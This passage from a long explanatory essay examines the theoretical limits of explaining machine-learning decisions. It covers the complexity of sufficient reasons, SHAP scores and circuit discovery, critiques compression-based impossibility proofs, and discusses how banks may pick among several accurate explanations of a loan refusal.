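| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the minimum sufficient reason? | NP-hard | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| How many applicants who share certain inputs would the model approve? | Easy | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

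A scorecard is a linear model because it adds up a separate contribution from each input. The small lender could write its rule as a scorecard, with 3 points for high debts, 2 for a missed payment, 1 for each of the other problems, and a refusal at 5 or more. The clerk can then find the minimum sufficient reason by taking the largest contributions first. High debts and the missed payment add up to 5 points, so she can stop there. Barceló and colleagues prove that this shortcut always works for linear models.

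More surprisingly, the minimum sufficient reason is hard to find even for a single decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model. This matters little in practice, because the questions on the applicant's path through the tree, together with her answers, are already a sufficient reason. If her path has six questions when two would have determined the decision, the bank can still give her all six.

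Counting with linear models is also easier in practice than its entry suggests. The scorecard has ten factors worth 0 to 20 points each, so if every whole number of points is possible, there are about 17 trillion possible applicants. A computer can count them without listing them all by adding one factor at a time and recording how many combinations produce each total from 0 to 200, which takes fewer than 43,000 additions. The problem becomes hard only when the points are numbers with many digits, and even then an efficient method can approximate the count closely. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks.

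For ensembles, Bassan and colleagues found that the number of trees matters more than their size. Three trees with 30 endings each have at most 27,000 combinations of endings, which a computer can check one by one. With 500 such trees, that maximum is a number with 739 digits. Making each tree tiny doesn't help in general, so a bank that wants a more explainable ensemble should use fewer trees rather than smaller ones. With linear models, by contrast, combining only two is enough to make the questions hard.

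### The price of exact feature scores

Banks are more likely to offer a feature attribution than a minimum sufficient reason. SHAP, a popular method for producing one, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts with an unknown applicant, reveals her inputs one at a time, and records how much each changes the model's expected output. Because the amount depends on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order:

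SHAP(X) = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {X}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n inputs. S is the set of inputs revealed before X in a given order, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary.

Suppose that applicants answer "yes" to each of the small lender's four questions half the time, independently of their other answers. The lender then refuses 31.25 percent of applicants on average, while its probability of refusing this applicant was 100 percent. SHAP divides the difference of 68.75 percentage points among her answers. Her debts receive about 43.2 points, the missed payment 14.1, and the new job and lack of savings 5.7 each. Each share is an average over every order in which the answers can be revealed, and the number of orders grows from 24 for four inputs to about 2.4 quintillion for 20.

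There is often a shortcut for computing SHAP scores. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the inputs are independent, computing the scores is essentially no harder than computing the model's average output. For a decision tree, that average is the sum of the contributions of its separate paths. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the scores are also easy to compute for a broad family of logical circuits that includes decision trees. But it also shows that for rules that list alternative grounds for a decision, even approximating a score or telling which of two inputs scores higher can be hard.

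For ensembles, the difficulty of computing SHAP scores depends on which output the bank wants to explain. If the output is the number of votes for refusal, the task is easy, because an engineer can score each tree and add the results. If the output is the majority decision, Bassan and colleagues show that computing the exact scores is #P-hard. The bank can therefore efficiently tell the applicant what raised her votes for refusal from an average of 150 to 312, but not necessarily what raised her chance of refusal. Computing exact scores is also #P-hard for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability and is among the simplest models in common use.

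The assumption of independence is also unrealistic for loans, since people with heavy debts are more likely to miss payments. The version of SHAP that is easy to compute is exact only for an imaginary population in which debts and missed payments are unrelated. An engineer could avoid the assumption by averaging over the bank's actual records, but Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact SHAP scores is then #P-hard, even for a model that just copies one of its inputs.

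### Finding circuits inside a network

Similar difficulties arise when researchers look for an explanation inside the network, as Anthropic's group did with circuit tracing. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of language models. They define a *sufficient circuit* as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are switched off.

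Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-hard if the circuit has to match the network on every input. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

Adolfi and colleagues offer an easier substitute called a quasi-minimal circuit. Suppose a researcher switches off neurons one by one. The whole network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron makes the output wrong. The neurons that remained just before that point are a sufficient circuit, and the next one removed is known to be essential to it. With 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 tests. But the circuit might contain 9,000 neurons of which only 40 do anything useful, and the researcher would not know which 40.

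The distinction may explain some disappointing experiments. Many automated methods remove a component whenever doing so has little effect, so they are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The circuits they find can look convincing on the inputs researchers test but fail on others, or include neurons that contribute nothing. Newer methods can need less computation but still face the same problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of network locations it examines. This is efficient, but unless P = NP, no method that always runs efficiently can always find the smallest circuit.

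### Ways around the worst case

All these proofs concern the worst case. To show that finding an explanation is NP-hard, a researcher describes how to turn any instance of a known hard problem, often a logical puzzle, into a model whose explanation would solve the puzzle. An efficient explanation method that worked on every model would therefore solve every such puzzle efficiently. The proof does not show that a model trained on loan records resembles the models constructed from these puzzles.

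Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that counterfactual explanations can be hard even to approximate. They score a proposed change by the distance between the resulting output and the desired one, plus a penalty for the change itself. If the inputs are discrete and P ≠ NP, no efficient method for neural networks with one hidden layer or for ensembles of trees can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one.

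A bank that refuses a loan applicant usually has records of people it approved. If one of them differs from her in 12 of 40 inputs, changing those 12 to match would reverse the refusal. An engineer can then restore her original answers one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves her approved. This takes about a dozen runs of the model, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest or easiest change. That could matter a great deal if the bank tells her to change jobs when paying off a credit card would have been enough. The advice may also describe an implausible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Ruling out implausible answers can make the problem computationally hard, even for a linear model, if a neural network scores plausibility.

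Sampling can also give an approximate check of a sufficient reason. The engineer can fix the applicant's debts and missed payment, fill in the other inputs at random 1,000 times, and run the model on each version. If the model refuses all 1,000, she can be 95 percent confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3 percent of cases generated this way. She cannot rule out an exception that occurs once in a million, and her random applicants may not resemble real ones. The procedure also checks only a set of inputs that someone has already proposed. According to the survey in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the smallest set that makes the decision probable, rather than certain, is still hard for ensembles and neural networks.

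If the engineer needs certainty, she can translate some NP problems into logical formulas and give them to a satisfiability solver, a program that often handles large formulas well. Its answer is guaranteed to be correct, but it may not finish by Friday.

The bank could instead restrict the model. In a monotonic model, a change such as higher debts can only count against the applicant. To check a sufficient reason, the engineer sets all the other inputs to their most favourable values and runs the model once. This makes checking easy, but the model will be less accurate wherever the real relationship is not monotonic. A little extra flexibility can also undo the benefit of restricting a model. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks that each read one input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that letting these networks read small groups of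 inputs makes minimum sufficient reasons as hard to find as they are for neural networks in general. The paper also gives efficient methods for cases where the model has few such interactions or the bank accepts a different definition of sufficiency.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to output, along with each prediction, a short set of inputs meant to be sufficient for it. This avoids a separate search for each applicant, but training does not guarantee that every set is sufficient or as short as possible, and verifying sufficiency is itself computationally hard for neural networks. The method also doesn't help someone already refused by a network trained without it.

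### When hardness is a real limit

NP-hardness describes how the time needed to find an explanation grows as models get larger, so it cannot show that a bank is unable to explain one particular refusal. For a fixed model with a fixed number of inputs, the search is finite and may be short. A bank that cites these theorems as an excuse should be able to say how many inputs its model has, which solvers its engineers tried and how long they ran.

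Researchers still don't know how often trained models are hard to explain in practice. Artelt and colleagues call for more research on average cases and note that existing shortcuts often produce useful explanations. They add that the theory has mostly ignored continuous inputs such as income. Adolfi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the poor results of circuit-finding methods so far are evidence that trained networks lack the convenient structure some hope for. This evidence is rather weak, because a method can also fail when it is badly designed. Adolfi and van Rooij's earlier paper on abstract models of biological networks, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), described the hardness as "intrinsic and irreducible". That is a fair description of the problem of finding a method that works on every network, but it is much too strong for any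 given network.

The results come closest to a principled limit when the request includes a universal guarantee. Suppose a regulator required banks to give every applicant the provably shortest sufficient reason within an hour, for any neural network with several hundred inputs. If P ≠ NP, no method would always meet this standard. Spending more on computers would barely help, because a bank that searched every set of inputs would have to double its computing power for each additional input. The limit would still depend on an unproved conjecture. It would also depend on the choice of model, since a scorecard with the same inputs would meet the requirement in a fraction of a second.

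When a request does not need the best possible answer, any limit on meeting it is a practical one. A few thousand runs of the model are usually enough to find an applicant some change that would have won her the loan, or a reason that holds in at least 99 percent of similar cases. Exact SHAP scores based on the bank's own records are in general hard to compute, however simple the model is. But a scorecard with ten factors has only 1,024 sets of factors to consider, and a computer could go through 50,000 past loans for each set in a few seconds.

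## Proofs that no short explanation can be completely faithful

Some researchers claim to have proved that complex AI systems make decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and short enough to understand. Yampolskiy (2019) made an early version of this claim in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and argues that advanced systems will make some such decisions. He exempts simple programs in narrow domains, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. His main concern is systems far more intelligent than people.

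His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but useless, since it would just copy the network. Naming only the two most important facts would make the explanation readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and the network could have decided differently without them.

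Whether that last step holds depends on the applicant. If her debts and missed payments are sufficient reason for the refusal, a letter citing only them would be short and entirely true, although it would omit how the network weighed everything else. If some of the other facts could have led to an approval, the letter would have to include them too. The example doesn't show which case is more common.

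In his general argument, Yampolskiy treats explaining as a form of lossless compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model, and an accurate one has to keep all the information relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every string without losing something. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter code of its own. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions likewise have no explanation that is both accurate and shorter than the model. A system could be limited to decisions it can explain, but he thinks it would then make worse ones.

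The counting argument is correct, but it proves only that incompressible strings exist. It doesn't show that the model behind any particular decision is one of them. It also doesn't show that everything in the model is relevant to the decision, which is the point in dispute.

### The shortest program

The standard measure of how far something can be shortened is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the digits 01 repeated a million times. The string has two million digits, but a program of about 60 characters can print it. If someone instead records two million coin flips, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, then almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer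 than one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 binary digits shorter than the string.

The choice of programming language makes little difference. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. A bigger difficulty is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program for a string shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high. The digits of pi, for example, look as patternless as coin flips, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

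Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes a remark by Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues that it "measures the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them". For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, learned from the rules and from playing against itself. Its network has millions of parameters, but anyone with the rules, the training program and the starting value of the random number generator could in principle reproduce the network. Those take up far less space than the parameters, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is fairly low, but this does not make its moves any easier to explain.

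A short description may therefore be useless to a reader. The impossibility proofs rely on the weaker assumption that a very long description is never useful, which is much easier to accept.

### Explanations as simpler functions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a general theory on this measure. An AI system is a function f, which assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao takes "simple enough" to mean that K(g), the Kolmogorov complexity of g, is at most some limit k. The theory then uses two quantities:

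ε(k) = the smallest error that any g with K(g) ≤ k can achieve

κ(δ) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has an error of at most δ

An applicant with ten minutes would want to know the first, and an auditor who will accept one mistake in a hundred would want the second. If we count parameters instead of bits, the two summaries of the bank's ensemble compared earlier show that ε(10) is at most 8 percent and ε(40) is at most 3 percent.

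Rao's central result is the *complexity gap theorem*. If an explanation g is simpler than the system f by more than a small constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also be a program for f. Then f would be as simple as g, which contradicts the assumption. An explanation with no errors must therefore be as complex as the system it explains.

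This is true, but it is little more than the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It guarantees only one disagreement, which may be unimportant. Suppose a bank uses its scorecard for everyone, except that it reverses the decision for 1,000 application numbers drawn at random from a billion. Recording which numbers it drew takes more than 21,000 bits, so the bank's full procedure is far more complex than the scorecard. Yet the scorecard alone correctly predicts and explains the decision for 999,999 applicants in a million, although the applicants whose decisions were reversed have good reason to complain.

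Rao tries to establish how large the error must be. The theorem states that the worst-case error of a simpler explanation is at least the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one. For yes-or-no decisions, an explanation that is wrong about one applicant has the same worst-case error as one that is wrong about every applicant. For a model that outputs a probability of default, two outputs can differ by as little as the computer's arithmetic allows, so the guaranteed error is practically zero. In both cases, the bound is the same no matter how much simpler the explanation is.

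A stronger result concerns functions chosen at random. Suppose a coin flip decides the output for each of the 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no inputs. Rao's argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 18 percent of the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With 20 inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries, so an explanation would need nearly 190,000 bits to get below that error. Rao states the result for any explanation shorter than about 2^n bits, but this can't be right, because an explanation that stored 90 percent of the table and answered "no" to everything else would be wrong on only about 5 percent of inputs. The proof bounds the chance that any one explanation does well and multiplies it by the number of possible explanations. When explanations can be nearly as long as the table, there are so many of them that the product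 is too large to prove anything.

Random functions therefore can't have short, accurate explanations. But a model that predicts repayment is not a random function. It can be right about new customers only because they resemble past customers in some systematic way, and a function with no patterns could not make use of that resemblance.

### More inputs, and smaller neighbourhoods

Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The result concerns functions whose output cannot change too quickly. Scale each of d inputs to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two applicants. To build an explanation with an error of at most δ, divide the space of possible applicants into small cubes and record the model's output at the centre of each. This requires about

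(L√d / 2δ)^d

cubes. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, one input needs 5 cubes, two need 64, four need 10,000, and ten need about 1.1 trillion.

This shows that a table of that size is enough, but not that a shorter explanation would fail. For example, the average of ten inputs satisfies the same limit on how fast the output can change, and a single line explains it perfectly.

Rao tries to show that the growth is unavoidable with a matching lower bound, under which every explanation of length k has an error of at least roughly L/2^(k/d). This theorem is false as stated. A model that gives every applicant a score of 0.5 obeys any limit on how fast scores can change, and "everyone scores 0.5" explains it without error. The proof wrongly treats the most that the output could vary within a region as the least that it does vary. Even if the theorem were true, it would not support the conclusion about exponential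 growth, because solving it for k gives a length of about d × log₂(L/δ), which is 33 bits for the ten inputs above, leaving aside constants.

Some functions need explanations of exponential length. If a coin flip determines whether a score bumps up or down in each cube, an accurate explanation has to record every flip. Whether trained models behave like this is an empirical question, and Rao gives one reason to think they often don't. Real data seldom fill the whole space of possible inputs. If records with 1,000 inputs lie close to a surface with only 10 dimensions, the exponent in the table's size is 10, not 1,000. Loan applications probably have some of this structure, because income, debts, rent and savings tend to move together.

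The refused applicant needs only a local explanation, and Rao proves that the best local explanation is never worse than the best global one of the same length, because anyone can use a global explanation locally. A much more ambitious theorem states that within a distance r of one applicant, the length of an explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, so local explanations would avoid the exponential growth almost entirely.

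Rao is right that one number is enough for a sufficiently small neighbourhood, because the output barely changes inside it. For a larger neighbourhood, Rao divides it into smaller regions and describes a program that finds the applicant's region and returns the right value for it. Unless a formula generates these values, the program must store one for each region, and the number of regions grows as (Lr/δ)^d. Rao's count of the program's length includes r, δ and L but leaves out the stored values. This omission matters because, if r is large enough for the neighbourhood to contain every possible applicant, the theorem would give all such models short global explanations, including the one built from coin flips.

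A short explanation can still be faithful in a small neighbourhood. With L equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.1, the explanation covers applicants within a distance of 0.1 and amounts to "people very like you score about 0.83", but she learns almost nothing from it.

### An impossibility theorem for regulators

In the last of the main theorems, Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to give up one of the three, by banning models above a certain complexity, accepting explanations with some error, or accepting that people will not be able to interpret the models.

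The argument is that an unrestricted model can be more complex than any explanation a person could take in, so every readable explanation of it must contain some error, and that this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens. The first claim follows from the complexity gap theorem. The second does not follow from anything Rao proves, because the bound on the size of the error stays the same however wide the gap becomes. The bank with 1,000 exceptions is a counterexample to it, at least if a regulator measures error by the share of applicants affected. If the exceptions were instead 10,000 numbers drawn from a hundred billion, the complexity gap would be more than ten times as wide, but the scorecard's error rate would fall to one in ten million.

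A weaker version is true by definition. If a regulator sets a maximum length k and a maximum error δ for explanations of a given model, and k is less than κ(δ), no bank can comply. This is still useful to anyone drafting rules, because a one-page summary of the ensemble that is right about every possible customer may not exist, while one that is right about 95 percent of them might. However, nobody can calculate κ(δ) in general. A bank can show that a requirement is achievable by producing an explanation that meets it, but it has no comparably simple way to show that a requirement is impossible.

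Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind, because it requires both transparency and accuracy in high-risk systems. The contradiction would exist only if the Act required a short function that reproduced the model's output on every input.

### An inequality with four conditions

The most careful attempt at an impossibility proof is a May 2026 preprint by the computer scientists Suzuki and Wang. They argue that four things cannot all be true: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

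The proofs do not define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and show that an explanation meeting the other three conditions can't be. This also rules out long explanations that follow a simple pattern, because a short program could replace them, just as a short program can print 01 a million times. Requiring a short explanation excludes the trivial answer of providing a downloadable language model's source code and parameters, which together are a completely faithful explanation of the model but are far too long for anyone to read.

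Their definition of complete faithfulness is demanding. From the explanation, a program fixed in advance must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. This excludes a serial number, which would identify the model without telling anyone how it behaves. For a single input, the main inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where the logarithms are to base 2 if programs are written in binary, and

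- x is the input and y is an output, normally the correct one;
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system produces y when given x, so −log Q(y|x) is zero if the system is certain to produce the correct output and large if it is unlikely to;
- e is a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on x, and |e| is its length in characters;
- L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text;
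- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x;
- c is a constant that depends on the programming language and on the program that reads explanations, but not on the system, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to send a message. Suppose one clerk wants to send y to another clerk who already has x. She first sends the explanation e, from which her colleague calculates the probability of every possible output. Both clerks then have the same list of probabilities, so they can agree on a code that gives likely outputs short names. They draw a line from 0 to 1, give each output a segment as long as its probability, and name an output by a point inside its segment. An output with a probability of one in eight needs about 3 bits, and in general y needs about −log Q(y|x) bits. The colleague uses the 2 log(L|e| + 1) bits to find where the explanation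 stops and the code begins.

The whole message, together with fixed instructions for decoding it, is a program that produces y from x, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y|x). Averaging this inequality over all the inputs and correct outputs in an environment shows that when the correct outputs are complex, either the system performs badly or its faithful explanations are long.

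For example, suppose the shortest program that produces the correct text from a prompt is 10,000 bits long, and the system produces that text with probability 1 in 2^2,000. The code takes 2,000 bits, so the explanation must contain nearly all of the other 8,000. Ignoring the constant, that is about 1,140 characters of plain English.

Unlike several of Rao's theorems, this one is correct for every system it applies to, including those that choose their outputs partly at random. Its importance depends on how much it requires in cases that people care about.

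### A refusal and a long reply

A loan decision has two possible outputs, "approve" and "refuse". A program that prints either one without reading the application is very short. So C(y|x) is never larger than a small constant, whether the file contains ten numbers or 3,000 words and whether the bank uses a scorecard or the largest language model. The right-hand side of the inequality stays small, so the theorem doesn't require a long explanation.

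A short explanation can also meet the definition. If the language model returns "refuse" with a probability of exactly 97 percent and "approve" with 3 percent, then a line giving those two figures is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on this application. For the ensemble, which gives the same answer every time, the single word "refuse" would be enough, though the applicant already knew that. The definition covers only what the system does with her file, so an explanation can satisfy it perfectly without telling her why.

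The theorem can require a longer explanation when the output is longer, but not one beyond human capacity. Suppose that a customer asks the bank's language model for a full account of its lending policy, and it writes 1,000 words. A program can always produce a text by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is at most about the length of the text. The inequality therefore requires a local explanation of at most about another 1,000 words. An explanation as long as the output may be disappointing, but a person could read it in just over four minutes at 238 words a minute, the average speed that Suzuki and Wang cite.

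The true length could be much greater. If the model generates its words partly at random, a completely faithful explanation must give the probability of every reply it could have produced, and the shortest way to do that may be to include most of the model. But this inequality doesn't prove that the length is greater, because it gives only a minimum, which is low for a single output.

### Where the inequality does require length

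The required length grows when an explanation has to cover many decisions at once. A million applications can be treated as one long input, and the million correct decisions as one long output. If the shortest program for getting from the first to the second has 400,000 bits, and the system's average uncertainty comes to 150,000 bits over the whole list, a completely faithful global explanation would need roughly 250,000 bits. That is about 36,000 characters, or a dozen pages. An auditor could read it in an afternoon, but an applicant would not. A bigger or more irregular set of correct decisions could require a dozen volumes.

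The division between the two terms matters because a set of outcomes can be complex for reasons unrelated to the model. Some borrowers default because they lose their jobs, and nobody can tell from the application forms which ones will. This randomness raises C(y|x), but it also raises −log Q(y|x), since no model can predict it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the problem. If they measured the environment by its randomness alone, the first term would always be at least as large on average, and the inequality would not constrain the explanation.

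To show that complexity can exceed randomness by any amount, they construct an environment with only one input, for which the correct output is always the same incompressible string. A good system can be certain of its answer, but it can give that answer only if it contains the string in some form, and any explanation that reproduces its behaviour must contain the string too. The example is artificial, but it shows that the theorem matters when the input determines the correct answer and no short program could work that answer out. One such case is a model that can recite a town's telephone directory. A faithful explanation of everything the model does would have to include the directory, though few people would count the directory as part of the reason for any particular answer.

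In the same paper, however, Suzuki and Wang prove that a simple system can perform well in a complex environment if "complex" refers to the environment's overall pattern of probabilities. If the probabilities of two outputs in a simple pattern change by a minute amount, and one of those outputs takes an enormous program to describe, the new pattern is as complex as that output. A system that follows the old pattern still performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. Like the bank with 1,000 exceptions, the new pattern differs from the simple rule in a way that takes a long description but hardly ever matters. This is why Suzuki and Wang measure complexity by individual outputs instead.

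They admit that nobody can calculate this quantity for a real environment. They think it is high for language because programs wrote poor text until large models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write well. They call this a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one for language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. It fails for Go, because AlphaGo Zero shows that a short program can produce excellent moves if it has enough time to run. The theorem therefore doesn't require explanations of Go moves to be long, so there must be some other reason why the machine's choices have baffled human players.

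In lending, evidence that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones suggests that a bank using a simple model may sacrifice little of the second condition, good performance. A scorecard's table of points is short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that complete faithfulness may be possible where a simpler model is acceptable, so their advice to regulators that AI explanations will always be incomplete is too broad.

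### Explaining the internal workings

Suzuki and Wang say their framework also covers a system's internal workings, because one can add the values of all its internal states to its output and apply the theorem to the longer output. This is their answer to the obvious objection that the applicant wants to know what happened inside the system, which a theorem about inputs and outputs doesn't address.

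The result then depends on the system. For the ensemble, the internal states might be the 500 votes, which take up 500 bits. The minimum length the inequality sets for an explanation that reproduces them is at most about 72 characters. If each tree reached its vote through five yes-or-no questions about the applicant, the complete record would have 2,500 answers, and the minimum would still be under 360 characters. The language model calculates thousands of numbers in each layer for every piece of text in a 3,000-word file. The inequality could require an explanation that reproduced all of them to be nearly as long as the shortest description of the model itself.

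Extending the theorem to internal states removes its conditions about performance and a complex environment. In the original theorem, y is the correct output, and the system performs well if it is likely to produce y. An internal state has no correct value apart from the one the system actually had, so once y includes these states, the theorem shows only that a complete record of the computation can't be shorter than its shortest description. This adds a minimum length to the requirement in Humphreys's definition of essential opacity that a person should know every relevant step. The limit is real for anyone who accepts that standard, but the refused applicant would have no use for several hundred million numbers, even if she could read them.

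### The price of completeness

These proofs show that a completely faithful explanation of complex behaviour must be long. If the behaviour cannot be compressed, no amount of money or ingenuity will produce a one-page account that reproduces all of it. This limit is principled for a given model and a given standard. It disappears if the bank can use a simpler model, or if the reader accepts an account that is right about nearly everyone or covers only the parts that matter to her. Compression theorems can't settle whether such a simplified account deserves to be called an explanation. Suzuki and Wang treat only complete faithfulness and leave partial faithfulness to future work.

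None of this shows that a particular decision lacks an adequate explanation. Another of Yampolskiy's arguments, which he calls *incomprehensibility*, comes closest. He writes that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program might explain why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long, and a much stronger system might make a move whose proof is too long for any human to follow. This argument is better than the one from compression because it concerns explaining a single decision rather than describing the whole system.

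However, a proof that the move was correct is a justification, and may have little to do with why the program played it. The program may have chosen the move because it scored highest in its search, whether or not anyone could prove that it wins. In lending, no proof of correctness is available at any length, because nobody knows whether the refused applicant would have repaid. She can still get a yes-or-no answer to whether the ensemble would have approved her without the missed payments.

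## Decisions with several explanations, or none in human terms

The refusal of a loan can have several short, accurate explanations. If correcting either of two faults in her application would have won the applicant the loan, nothing in the model determines which fault is *the* reason for the refusal. The decision may also have depended on a pattern for which people have no concept. Both problems would remain even if explanations were easy to produce and read.

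### What a feature score leaves open

Feature attributions look like a way to settle the matter, because they give every input its share of the blame. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many kinds of model the scores can't reliably answer a question that applicants often have, which is what would happen if one input changed a little. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

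- *completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group;
- *linearity*: if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's score depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

The theorem also requires that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that some of the comparison group have values outside the range she is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are a good guide.

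A small example shows why the scores fail. Suppose two models estimate an applicant's risk of default from debts alone, and the comparison group is two customers whose debts are 20 and 70 percent of their incomes.

| Debts as a share of income | 20% | 40% | 45% (the applicant) | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk according to model A | 10% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Risk according to model B | 10% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 70% |

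Both models give the comparison customers an average risk of 40 percent and the applicant a risk of 60 percent. Since debts are the only input, completeness requires the score for debts to be 20 points in both models. But if she cut her debts to 40 percent of her income, model A would give her a lower risk and model B a higher one. Models that agree near the applicant can also produce different scores. A third model could match A between 40 and 50 percent but give the comparison customers risks of 50 and 90 percent, which would make the score minus 10. Her question is about people very like her, but the score depends on the risks a model gives to people with very different debts.

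To state the result exactly, suppose she uses the score to guess whether the model's output rises or falls with her debts. Let p be the lowest probability, among all the models where it rises, that she guesses "rises", and let q be the corresponding probability for "falls". The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, so no way of using the score can guarantee better results than a coin.

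This result concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change an input and whether a small change mattered. Simpler methods that consider only the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

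The obstacle disappears if someone tests the narrower question directly. In the example, an engineer can run the model with debts of 40 and 50 percent and compare the outputs. To be sure that the output doesn't jump somewhere in between, she needs an upper bound on how fast it can change. Given such a bound, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, more than 90 percent of the time, whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group, but a bank can easily do 20,000. The limit is therefore principled for an applicant who sees only the scores, and practical for anyone who can run the model.

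### When the bank chooses the explanation

The choice among accurate explanations matters most when the people who give and receive them want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *cooperative* contexts, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from *adversarial* ones, such as a customer contesting a bank's refusal. Having several explanations is useful in a cooperative context, but in an adversarial one the bank can choose whichever is hardest to challenge.

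Whoever explains a decision may have many explanations to choose from. On a standard German credit-risk dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. On another dataset, four feature attribution methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and the same model.

The bank also chooses the model, and two models that make nearly the same decisions may produce different explanations. In one experiment, a linear model and an ensemble of trees agreed on 94 percent of cases, but their SHAP scores could differ even for people on whom they agreed. In another, the SHAP scores of a classifier that was right 96 percent of the time were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels, so scores can apparently look sensible even when the model has learned nothing.

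Even with the method and model fixed, the bank can choose the comparison group. Suppose its model starts from a default risk of 20 percent and adds 30 points for living in a certain district and 20 for a missed payment. The applicant lives in the district and has missed a payment, so her risk is 70 percent. One customer in ten lives in the district, and one in four has missed a payment, both there and elsewhere. If the bank compares her with all its customers, SHAP assigns 27 points to the district and 15 to the missed payment. If it compares her only with people from her own district, SHAP assigns nothing to the district and still assigns 15 to the missed payment. Both calculations are correct, but only the first would make her suspect discrimination.

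People also give misleading reasons. Bordt and colleagues point out that we trust human explanations partly because the exchange continues, and someone who keeps giving bad explanations eventually loses credibility. A loan refusal is often a single exchange, so the bank risks little by choosing the explanation that suits it.

They conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for its decision. This is right if it means that nothing in the model singles out one of the hundred explanations, but that doesn't mean there are no facts to find. The hundred counterfactuals can all be true, since each describes a different change, and the attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The danger is that the bank chooses which true explanation to give, so it could tell the applicant that 15 years in the same job would have got her the loan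 and never mention the district.

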